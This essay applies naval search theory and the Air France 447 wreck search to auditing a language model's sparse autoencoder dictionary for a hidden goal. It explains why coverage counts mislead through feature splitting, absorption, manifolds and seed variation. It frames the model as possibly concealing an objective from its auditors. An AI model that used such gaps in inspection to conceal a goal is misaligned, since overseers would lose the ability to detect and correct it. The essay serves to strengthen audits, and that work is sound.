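# Search coverage in a neural network when the space depends on the feature dictionary

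## How coverage is measured at sea, and what a feature dictionary is

Search coverage is the share of the possible places that a search has examined. Naval analysts worked out how to measure it while hunting submarines, and rescue services use the same methods to look for wrecks and life rafts. Coverage also matters when an auditor searches a language model for a hidden goal, an objective that the model pursues but that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Suppose the auditor has a feature dictionary, which is a long list of directions in the model's internal numbers. Each direction seems to correspond to some property of the text the model is processing. The auditor reads a description of every entry, finds no sign of a hidden goal, and must report how much of the model the search covered.

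"The whole dictionary" is a true answer but not very useful, because the people who made the dictionary chose how many entries it has, and it may not have an entry for every property that the model represents. The question has a better answer at sea, because the seabed doesn't depend on who charts it.

### Search theory

The theory of search began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War (*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, 2026). Bernard Koopman wrote its founding texts. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), which simplifies his work for rescue planners, starts from two conditions for success, that searchers look in the right place and that they be able to detect the target when they pass it. The chance of success is the product of their probabilities.

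Planners express the first condition as a prior map, which divides the region into cells and gives each cell a probability that the target is there. These probabilities add up to 1. For the second condition, planners estimate a detection probability for each cell, the chance that the search finds the target if it is there. They then multiply the two probabilities for each cell and add up the products to get the chance that the whole search succeeds.

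The detection probability depends on the sensor and on how far it travels. A sensor's sweep width W is roughly the width of the strip it clears. Over a track of length L, the sensor sweeps an area WL, and dividing by the region's area A gives the coverage factor, C = WL/A. C counts overlapping area each time it is swept, so it can exceed 1 and is not the fraction of the region covered.

Koopman's random-search formula turns C into a detection probability. Cut the track into n short pieces and scatter them independently over the region. Each piece sweeps an area WL/n, so a target that is equally likely to be anywhere escapes one piece with probability 1 − WL/(nA). It escapes all of them with that probability raised to the power n, which approaches e^(−C) as n grows. Therefore

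detection probability = 1 − e^(−C).

At C = 1 the searchers have swept an area equal to the whole region, but the formula gives a detection probability of only 0.63 because some sweeps overlap and leave gaps elsewhere. Doubling the effort raises it to 0.86. The derivation assumes a motionless target with a uniform prior, independent pieces of track, and a sensor that finds everything within half a sweep width and nothing beyond it. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the result as a lower bound for organised searches, though the probability can fall below it if the target drifts and the search pattern does not move with it. At C = 1, evenly spaced tracks give 0.79 under a standard model of visual detection and 1 with a perfect sensor. The planner therefore has to know the sensor to estimate where the probability falls between 0.63 and 1.

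A search that finds nothing still changes the map. If p is the probability beforehand that the target is in a given place, and d is the detection probability there, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a failed search as

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The numerator is the chance that the target is there and the search missed it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, either because it missed the target or because the target is elsewhere. The Coast Guard records only the numerator, so an area with a 60 per cent chance of holding the target drops to 15 per cent after a search with d = 0.75. This is convenient for comparing cells, and the remainders across the whole map add up to the chance that all the searching so far would have failed. But 15 per cent is too low as the probability that the target is in the area, which is 27 per cent after dividing by the denominator.

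For the auditor, p is the probability that the model has a hidden goal at all, and d is the chance that the whole search would have found it if there is one. In a wreck search p usually has a different meaning, because wreck hunters generally know that there is a wreck. If p = 0.3 and d = 0.8, a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 0.079. If d is only 0.3, the probability falls only to 0.23. To get it below 0.01, the auditor would need a d of about 0.98.

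The value of d has to come from outside the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden goal would have an entry in the dictionary with probability 0.4, and that the auditor would recognise the entry, if it existed, with probability 0.75. Then d = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, even though the auditor has read every entry. Without a value for d, or at least a range, the auditor cannot say how much the failed search should change anyone's belief that a hidden goal exists.

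### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, established that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position, but undersea searches in 2009 and 2010 did not find it. The BEA then asked a team of search analysts for a new probability map. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team made it.

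The analysts' prior map mixed three distributions. The first spread the probability evenly over the 40-mile circle. The second concentrated it near the last known position, based on nine earlier accidents in which aircraft lost control at cruising altitude. For the third, the analysts started from where ships had recovered bodies and traced their drift backwards through the winds and currents. They gave the first two distributions a weight of 0.35 each and the third 0.3, because nobody knew the currents well. They then drew 75,000 points from this mixture. For each failed search, in order, they reduced the weight of each point according to the chance that the search would have found a wreck there.

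That required a detection probability for every search, and the analysts discounted the nominal figures. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, a delay that seemed unlikely if the search had worked as well as the standard detection tables implied. So the analysts assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective, for unknown reasons, for most of that time. This meant d could not exceed 0.3 anywhere on the map, however many flights had passed over.

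The search for the locator beacons was harder to judge. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have emitted a sound signal under water, and two ships listened for 31 days along the expected flight path. The analysts set the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.9, capping it there because manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. They put the chance that a given beacon survived the crash at 0.8. The probability of detecting at least one beacon was then 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The analysts took a weighted average of 0.77, so a point within range of a ship's track kept 0.23 of its weight before renormalisation.

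Stone and colleagues describe applying this factor for each track that came within range. Two passes would leave about a 0.05 chance of missing the beacon. That is right if the passes are independent, but a dead beacon is silent on every pass, so more passes would not detect it.

The analysts had doubts about the beacons, so they produced a second map that assumed neither had worked. This in effect set d to zero for the whole listening search and restored the probability that the search had removed. If a patch of seabed has a probability of 0.3, one failed search lowers it to 0.09 when d = 0.77 but leaves it at 0.3 when d = 0.

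On 3 April 2011, after about a week of renewed searching, searchers found the wreck in a high-probability area of the second map. The ships had listened there in 2009, and the analysts described the area as "thoroughly covered by the passive search". A recovered beacon produced no signal when the BEA tested it with a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to compute one joint distribution over beacon failure and wreck position than to make two separate maps.

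So searchers had already visited the place where the wreck lay and had missed it. They can deal with an unvisited place by going there, but they need a different sensor where a search has missed its target. This patch of seabed belonged to both classes, since the listening ships had covered it and sonar had not. The sonar search of August 2009 went to an area where the ships had not listened, and the 2010 search began in a rectangle to the north and west that an earlier drift study had given as a 95 per cent confidence zone. A chart with the listened-to area shaded as "done" would have been a poor guide to the wreck's location, even though it accurately recorded where the ships went.

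An auditor can make the same mistake with a dictionary. If the model represents its hidden goal in a form the dictionary cannot show, rereading the entries or giving them to a second reader won't reveal the goal, just as another pass won't detect a dead beacon.

### What a coverage fraction needs

A coverage fraction is the size of the searched part of a space divided by the size of the whole space. To calculate it, a searcher needs a space of possible places, a measure that gives each part a size, and a record of which parts have been searched. For Flight 447, the space was the disc of seabed within 40 nautical miles of the last known position, and the record was the ships' tracks and the areas sonar had scanned.

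Coverage at sea can be measured by area or by probability. The inner circle of 20 nautical miles makes up a quarter of the disc by area. But it holds about 96 per cent of the probability under the distribution from the nine earlier accidents, a circular normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles. Someone who had searched only the inner circle could therefore report a coverage of 25 or 96 per cent, and the second figure would matter more to anyone deciding whether to continue. Both figures refer to the same seabed, and anyone with the map can convert one into the other. Before the final search, FlightGlobal reported an analysis by Metron, the firm where three of the four analysts worked, which found that the earlier efforts had "effectively searched only 58%" of the region. People could dispute that figure without having to dispute which seabed it referred to.

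Inside a network that last point is no longer secure. To see why, one has to know how a feature dictionary comes about.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one token. The count of these numbers is fixed, which would make them convenient places to search, but a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, and under this hypothesis the network represents more features than an activation has numbers by giving the features directions that overlap a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal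 workings of models, caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

If features are directions, a searcher needs a list of those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to produce such a list. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list, called the feature dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which may or may not match a feature of the network. This causes much of the difficulty, because the auditor reads latents but wants to draw conclusions about features.

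Write h for an activation. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one coefficient for each latent:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in).

Here W_in is a matrix and b_in a vector, both learned, and σ in the simplest version replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions in proportion to their coefficients:

ĥ = W_out z.

The columns of W_out are the directions, so W_out is the dictionary itself. (Many versions also add a constant vector.) Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

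loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that the designer chooses. This penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. Designers would prefer to penalise the number of non-zero coefficients directly, but that number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Designers usually fix each direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the coefficients smaller and the directions longer, without making the SAE any sparser.

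A toy case shows the steps. Let activations have three numbers and let the dictionary have four latents, with directions

- latent 1: (1, 0, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- latent 3: (0, −0.8, 0.6)
- latent 4: (0.6, 0, −0.8)

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of these same directions and subtracts 0.1. For h = (2.1, 3.3, 3.9), the results are 2.0, 5.0, −0.4 and −1.96. Setting the negative results to zero gives z = (2, 5, 0, 0). The decoder adds twice the first direction to five times the second and obtains ĥ = (2, 3, 4). The reconstruction error is (0.1, 0.3, −0.1), with a squared length of 0.11. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.07 and the loss is 0.18. An analyst would describe this token as a combination of latents 1 and 2. That description omits whatever the network represents in the remaining (0.1, 0.3, −0.1).

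Two summary numbers accompany nearly every dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token; the token above contributes a 2. Some SAEs set this number directly, by keeping only the k largest coefficients, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as a common range for k. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

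FVU = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If every token had an error like the one above and the total variance were 2.2, the FVU would be 0.05. The two numbers pull against each other, since a smaller λ lets more latents switch on and usually lowers the error, so an FVU without its L0 is hard to interpret.

Variance weights features by size and frequency, so an FVU of 0.05 does not mean that 95 per cent of the space is covered. A dictionary can omit a feature that appears on one token in a million, or that the network represents with small numbers, with no visible change in the FVU. Nobody knows whether a hidden goal would be large or frequent, so a dictionary with a low FVU could still miss it.

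Counting latents is the other obvious measure, and the auditor in the opening example used it implicitly. Its weakness is that the designer sets the total. The dictionary size is the length of an activation multiplied by an expansion factor, and Barez and colleagues report that factors of 4 to 8 are standard in the middle layers of a model. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the latents may also be dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. An auditor may reasonably want to exclude these, but one threshold the survey mentions, activity on fewer than 0.01 per cent of inputs, could also exclude a latent for a goal that appears only in rare circumstances.

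A latent can also mislead an auditor who does read it. Analysts describe a latent by finding what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The description can be accurate for those texts while the latent fails to activate on others where it should, so the auditor may still miss what is there. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because a narrower latent for that word has taken over part of its direction.

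Feature splitting is the most direct problem for a count of latents. When the dictionary is made larger, several narrower latents can replace one broad one. A small dictionary may have a single latent for "bank" in every sense, while a larger one has separate latents for investment banks and river banks. Such splits change the denominator of the coverage fraction, whether they make the dictionary more precise or produce detectors for particular words that tell an analyst little.

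In the toy dictionary, an auditor who has read latents 1 and 2 has covered two of four entries, or 50 per cent. If a larger dictionary splits latent 2 in two, the same reading covers three of five entries, or 60 per cent. If it instead splits the unread latent 3 into three, the same reading covers two of six, or 33 per cent. The percentage changes, even though the network and the auditor's knowledge of it do not, because a count gives each new latent the same weight as the one it helped to replace. Dividing a square of seabed into four leaves the fraction searched unchanged, because each quarter receives only its share of the old square's area and probability.

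## Dictionaries of eight sizes for one layer of GPT-2

The simplest coverage fraction for a network is the number of latents whose descriptions the auditor has read, divided by the number of latents in the dictionary. The dictionary is the space, and every latent has size 1. Splitting changed this fraction in the toy dictionary, but in a real network splits might be rare or their effects might cancel out.

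In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. All eight were trained on the same 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty, and only the dictionary size differed. The last column below is for a hypothetical auditor with time to read 768 latents.

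| Latents in the dictionary | L0 | Mean squared error | Coverage after reading 768 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 100% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 50% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 25% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 12.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 6.3% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 3.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 1.6% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.8% |

The same amount of reading covers 100 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 0.8 per cent of the largest. Over that range the squared error falls by 58 per cent, while L0 hardly changes after the first two doublings, so the larger dictionaries describe activations more accurately with about as many latents per token. The last doubling still reduces the error by 6 per cent, so no size in the table is an obvious place to stop.

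### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic. The list is unique if different methods of searching for it would give the same result, complete if it contains every feature the network uses, and atomic if no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones.

If a dictionary met all three conditions, every auditor would divide the count by the same total, although the count would still treat rare and common features as equally large. Uniqueness fails even between dictionaries of the same size when they start from different random seeds. The experiments on GPT-2 mostly test completeness and atomicity.

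An example from the same paper shows what goes wrong without atomicity. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input is one coloured shape. Two dictionaries of different sizes both describe every input perfectly. The smaller has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. The larger has nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

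Suppose an auditor has examined everything to do with "blue". In the small dictionary, the auditor has covered 1 of 6 latents, or 17 per cent. In the large dictionary for the same network, the auditor has covered 3 of 9, or 33 per cent, because "blue" is spread over the latents for the blue circle, the blue square and the blue triangle.

Weighting each latent by how often it activates does not help. If all combinations are equally common, "blue" accounts for a sixth of all activity in the small dictionary and a third in the large one.

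No constant factor converts one figure into the other. With c colours and s shapes, "blue" makes up 1/(c + s) of the small dictionary and 1/c of the large one. For 3 colours and 30 shapes, the coverage is 3 per cent in the small dictionary and 33 per cent in the large one. To convert between them, an auditor would need to know which latents are combinations of which others, and in a real network that is part of what the auditor is trying to find out.

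### Stitching

Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one to find out what the smaller one lacked, a procedure they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, so an analyst can add a term from a larger SAE, keeping the latent's direction and the coefficient that the larger SAE's encoder computes, and then measure the error again.

If the error falls, the added latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably already represented what the latent adds, and the sum now contains it twice. In the toy dictionary, a second copy of latent 2 would turn the reconstruction (2, 3, 4) into (2, 6, 8).

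Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. They classed the latent as novel if this was below 0.7 and as a reconstruction latent if it was above. They chose 0.7 after looking at the data, because adding latents below that value tended to reduce the error, while adding latents above it tended to increase it.

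This division let them turn a smaller dictionary into a larger one step by step. They first added the novel latents one at a time, which raised L0 and lowered the error. They then linked each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary whose cosine similarity with it exceeded 0.7. These links form groups, such as one latent in the smaller dictionary and the two that it split into. In each group, they replaced all the old members with the new ones at once, which lowered L0 on average. Repeating the procedure took them from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings. The main text reports that the swaps reduced the error on average, but an appendix reports that they generally increased it.

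Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 have no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's squared error averages 3.29, against 2.70 on other tokens. The larger SAE's error is also higher on these tokens, but by 0.29 instead of 0.59. This suggests that the tokens are somewhat harder to reconstruct for both SAEs, and the missing latent plausibly explains the rest of the smaller SAE's increase. The researchers found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 latents, which is their evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete.

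Stitching also suggests a better way to count coverage. Suppose the auditor has read all 768 latents of the smaller dictionary and then receives the larger one. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 879 have a close match among those already read. If the auditor counts them all as covered, coverage is 57 per cent.

This figure accounts for the overlap between the dictionaries, but it depends on the threshold. When Leask and colleagues repeated the comparison on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the threshold that best separated the two kinds of latent was 0.4. A latent with a best match of 0.5 would therefore count as already covered in Gemma but as unexplored in GPT-2.

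### The "Einstein" latent

Some reconstruction latents matched several latents of the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". To see whether the latents of a large dictionary are compounds, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of their second-largest dictionary rather than on activations. This meta-SAE has 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and uses about four of them to rebuild each direction.

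The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

The researchers tested these decompositions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which also wrote the descriptions. For each latent, the model received the descriptions of that latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right for 73 per cent of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough to identify the right one.

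The meta-SAE explains 55.47 per cent of the variance of the directions, which leaves an FVU of about 0.45. Much of "Einstein" may therefore lie outside its meta-SAE components. The decompositions show that latents share components, but not that latents consist only of those components.

Further evidence for the shared components comes from a test in which the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the latents of a small dictionary can serve as the building blocks of a large one.

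An auditor who reads the description of one latent has covered 0.002 per cent of the 49,152 latents. But a latent typically uses four of the 2,304 meta-latents, or 0.17 per cent, which is about 85 times as large a share.

Designers can try to make latents less divisible. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE and penalised any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The penalised SAE and a control SAE each had 20,480 latents. Compared with the control, the average correlation between the activity of pairs of latents was 7.5 per cent lower and the squared error was 9.3 per cent higher. Where the control had one latent for the word "too", the penalised SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The change is modest, but it means that two dictionaries with the same number of latents can also divide the network differently.

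Levinson adds that "Einstein" may be a good use of a dictionary entry even though it is divisible. An auditor might agree, because a single latent for a whole hidden goal would probably be easier to recognise than several latents for its parts, each of which also appears in text unrelated to the goal.

### Why sparsity favours splitting and combination

Much of this is explained by the loss that trains an SAE, which includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. In the toy example, latents 1 and 2 rebuilt (2, 3, 4) with coefficients 2 and 5, which add up to 7. A single latent that pointed at (2, 3, 4) would need a coefficient of only √29, or about 5.4. With λ = 0.01, the penalty would fall from 0.070 to 0.054 and the reconstruction would be the same.

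This holds for any two latents that point in different directions, because a straight line to a point is shorter than a route with a corner. If the dictionary has spare entries, training can therefore lower the loss by giving a common combination its own latent, even if the network doesn't treat the combination as a unit.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy if no small change can improve it. One condition concerns pairs of latents, a and b. Write z for the coefficient of b on a given token and m for its average over all tokens, and define

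r = (z − m) / m.

This equals −1 whenever b is inactive. If θ is the angle between the directions of a and b, then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of r on tokens where a is inactive.

Let a be "dog" and b be "labrador". Labradors are dogs, so "labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, and r is always −1 on those tokens. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate directions for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" activates only when "dog" does.

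Training can get around this in two ways. In feature splitting, it replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed. In feature absorption, it keeps a broad latent that activates on every dog except labradors, much as the latent for words that start with S fails to activate on "short". Either way, the latents no longer activate together, so they easily satisfy the condition.

Dorrell checked this on another SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On the kind of text used in training, none of the 14 million pairs among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent represented islands and beaches in ordinary web text but activated inside nested indentation in code, where an auditor relying on its description would have misread it.

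If splitting stopped at some dictionary size, the auditor could use that size as a natural denominator. On Dorrell's analysis, splitting stops only when the data run out. When latents are plentiful, one optimal dictionary has a latent for each datapoint, except that datapoints on the same ray from the SAE's constant vector can share a latent, and points close enough to that vector need none. For an SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the limit could be as high as 300 million latents, and 768 latents would be 0.0003 per cent of that dictionary.

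No one trains SAEs of that relative size, and the theory describes an ideal optimum that an ordinary encoder may not reach. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal. But the conditions make it hard to treat splitting as an accident of a few badly trained SAEs.

### Features that form a curve

So far we have treated each feature as one direction, but some features seem to have more dimensions. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly around a circle in the activations of several language models. Researchers call this kind of structure a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which the represented value changes smoothly.

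An SAE can describe a circle only with straight directions, and no number of them is obviously right. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that dozens of latents could cover it, each active on a short arc, an arrangement they call tiling. Each added latent lowered the loss a little.

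Tiling matters for coverage because those latents could have gone to rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. Let feature i occur with probability p_i, let n_i be the number of latents it receives, and let L_i(n_i) be the loss that remains for it. Training then looks for the allocation that minimises

p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + …,

where the n_i add up to the dictionary size N. Suppose that p_i falls in proportion to i^(−(1+α)) as features get rarer, and that the loss on each feature falls in proportion to n^(−β) as it receives more latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to

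N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, doubling the dictionary would increase the number of features it contains by only about 62 per cent.

In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold of this kind and every other feature needed a single latent. An SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold. An auditor who read only those latents would report 97 per cent coverage after examining one feature.

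Whether real SAEs behave like this is uncertain. If each latent stands for one feature, latent activation frequencies in SAEs for Gemma 2 suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured a β of about 0.05, which would be low enough to cause the problem. But when they also let the points vary in distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension. A circle would then take four latents, and tiling would hardly affect the count.

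In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on its activations and examined features such as years, days and colours. The SAEs spread each manifold over many overlapping and partly redundant latents, which the researchers call dilution, rather than using a compact set of a few latents that together span the whole manifold. Among the latents for years, most SAEs had some for the final digit, which activate once every ten years, and others for the decade.

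The tiling they found is less extreme than in the simulation, but a single feature can still take up many entries. Tiling also makes those entries hard to group. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of recognising which latents belong to the same manifold, using only three latents from each of three manifolds. Cosine similarity between directions failed, while statistics on which latents activate together worked much better.

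This is a problem for stitching, which uses cosine similarity to decide which latents are new. Suppose a small dictionary covers a circle with three latents 120 degrees apart, and a larger one adds a fourth halfway between two of them. The fourth has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its neighbours, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so it counts as novel even though it belongs to a feature that the small dictionary already represents.

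### What larger dictionaries add

Someone who prefers large dictionaries can reply that many of the latents in them are not repeats. The fraction searched should then fall, just as it would if a new survey found more seabed. The smaller dictionary's 100 per cent would be the misleading figure.

The stitching results support part of this reply. When Leask and colleagues added all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, the squared error fell by almost 10 per cent. The full difference in error between the two SAEs is 18 per cent, so latents without a close match account for roughly half of the improvement. The phrase "make sure" is a plausible example of something the small dictionary lacked.

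However, a low cosine similarity does not prove that a latent is new. An equal mixture of two perpendicular latents has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which just counts as a match. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, even if all three were already in the dictionary. The novel latents reduced the error, whereas latents that only repeated what the smaller SAE could reconstruct would usually have increased it, so the novel ones must contribute something as a group. But the threshold cannot distinguish new features from refinements of old ones among the 657.

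Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer stronger support for large dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, and a longer tail of narrow ones. If the larger dictionaries had only split broad latents into narrower ones, the broad latents should have disappeared.

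Some latents temporarily disappeared as the dictionary grew. One for words that start with "a" became harder to find, then returned in the largest dictionaries. It no longer became harder to find when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest ones had.

These SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each text and have no penalty on their sum, so until the limit is reached, they are not penalized for using two latents where one would do. Dorrell's argument about the penalty therefore applies to them less directly, and choosing the limit well may prevent some splitting. The result may not carry over to the token-by-token activations of a language model, but it suggests that a large dictionary can keep most of what a small one contains, which some researchers take as evidence for a privileged dictionary.

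Even so, the count is a poor measure of coverage. About 2,900 latents from the dictionary of 4,096 persist in the largest dictionary, where they make up 2.2 per cent of the 131,072 latents. An auditor who had read the whole smaller dictionary would have seen many of the most common features but could claim only 2.2 per cent coverage.

The coverage fraction can also fall while the detection probability rises. Suppose an auditor who has read all 768 latents of the small GPT-2 dictionary moves to the one with 1,536, counts the latents that match those as already read, and reads 100 of the novel ones. Coverage drops from 100 to 64 per cent, although the auditor has looked in more places and is more likely to have found a hidden goal.

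### Latents that repeat or mix concepts

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) list the criteria a dictionary would need to meet for its latents to be sensible units of explanation, which they call atomic interpretable units. Different latents should represent different concepts, every concept should have a latent, each latent should represent only one concept, no latent should be dead, and few should be active on any one input. All but the last of these criteria amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, so a dictionary that met them would have as many latents as there are concepts.

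Such a match requires the right number of latents. Some concepts have no latent or share one if there are too few, and the surplus latents are dead or duplicate others if there are too many. The right number depends on how finely one wants to distinguish concepts, and nobody knows it for a layer of a real language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes the dictionary size, which the designer chooses, from the unknown number of features.

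Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, with particular attention to dominant latents, those that contribute the largest average share of the total activation. To test whether a latent represents one concept, they had a language model use the latent's description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate it. The ranking was entirely correct 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. Random ordering would be correct 17 per cent of the time. The difference is small and did not appear in two of the seven types of SAE. But it means that the latents an auditor encounters most often are slightly harder to describe.

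Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. In the median SAE, a latent from the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many partners with a cosine similarity above 0.7 as the average active latent. Some of these pairs have almost the same direction but activate on different text, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model, one latent activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the test sample they activated 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together.

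Counting such pairs separately may count a single direction in the network twice. An auditor could merge them to correct the count, but an auditor who read only one of the two would then get credit for text they had never considered, because the description of the latent for "the" does not mention possessives.

Weighting latents by their share of the activation would change the figure far more. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. If that held for a dictionary of 98,304 latents, an auditor who read those ten would cover 0.01 per cent by count and 7.8 per cent by activation. A latent for a goal that appears only in rare circumstances would add almost nothing to coverage by activation, so the auditor could reach high coverage without reading it.

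## Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

The eight GPT-2 dictionaries differed in size, but an auditor who fixes the size, data and model in advance can still get different dictionaries for the same layer by changing only the random seed. The seed determines the random numbers from which SAE training begins. The SAE's loss has many local minima, settings that no small change can improve, and the starting point influences which of them training reaches.

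### Two seeds and nine seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries that differ only in their random seed have in common. The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they first used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents between two dictionaries with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the decoder directions and the encoder directions, which determine when a latent activates. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

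Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent, although they were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Suppose an auditor reads every latent in one of the two Llama dictionaries. If each dictionary has N latents and they share 0.3N, the two together contain 2N − 0.3N = 1.7N different latents. The auditor has covered 100 per cent of one dictionary but only 1/1.7, or about 59 per cent, of the combined set. The single dictionary is no better a denominator than the combined set, because the auditor could just as easily have trained the other dictionary first.

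More seeds make the pool larger. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. These contribute 9 × 0.35N = 3.15N latents to the pool. The remaining 5.85N each belong to a group of two to nine matching latents, so they add 0.65N to 2.9N distinct latents. If the matches are consistent with each other, the pool holds 3.8N to 6.1N latents, and reading one dictionary covers 16 to 26 per cent of it.

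The share of latents unique to one dictionary fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that approaches zero. If this pattern holds beyond nine seeds, every new dictionary will add latents and the pool will have no final size. The auditor also can't easily estimate the number of unseen features by capture-recapture, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) illustrates with tagged animals, because the method needs individuals that keep their identity between samples.

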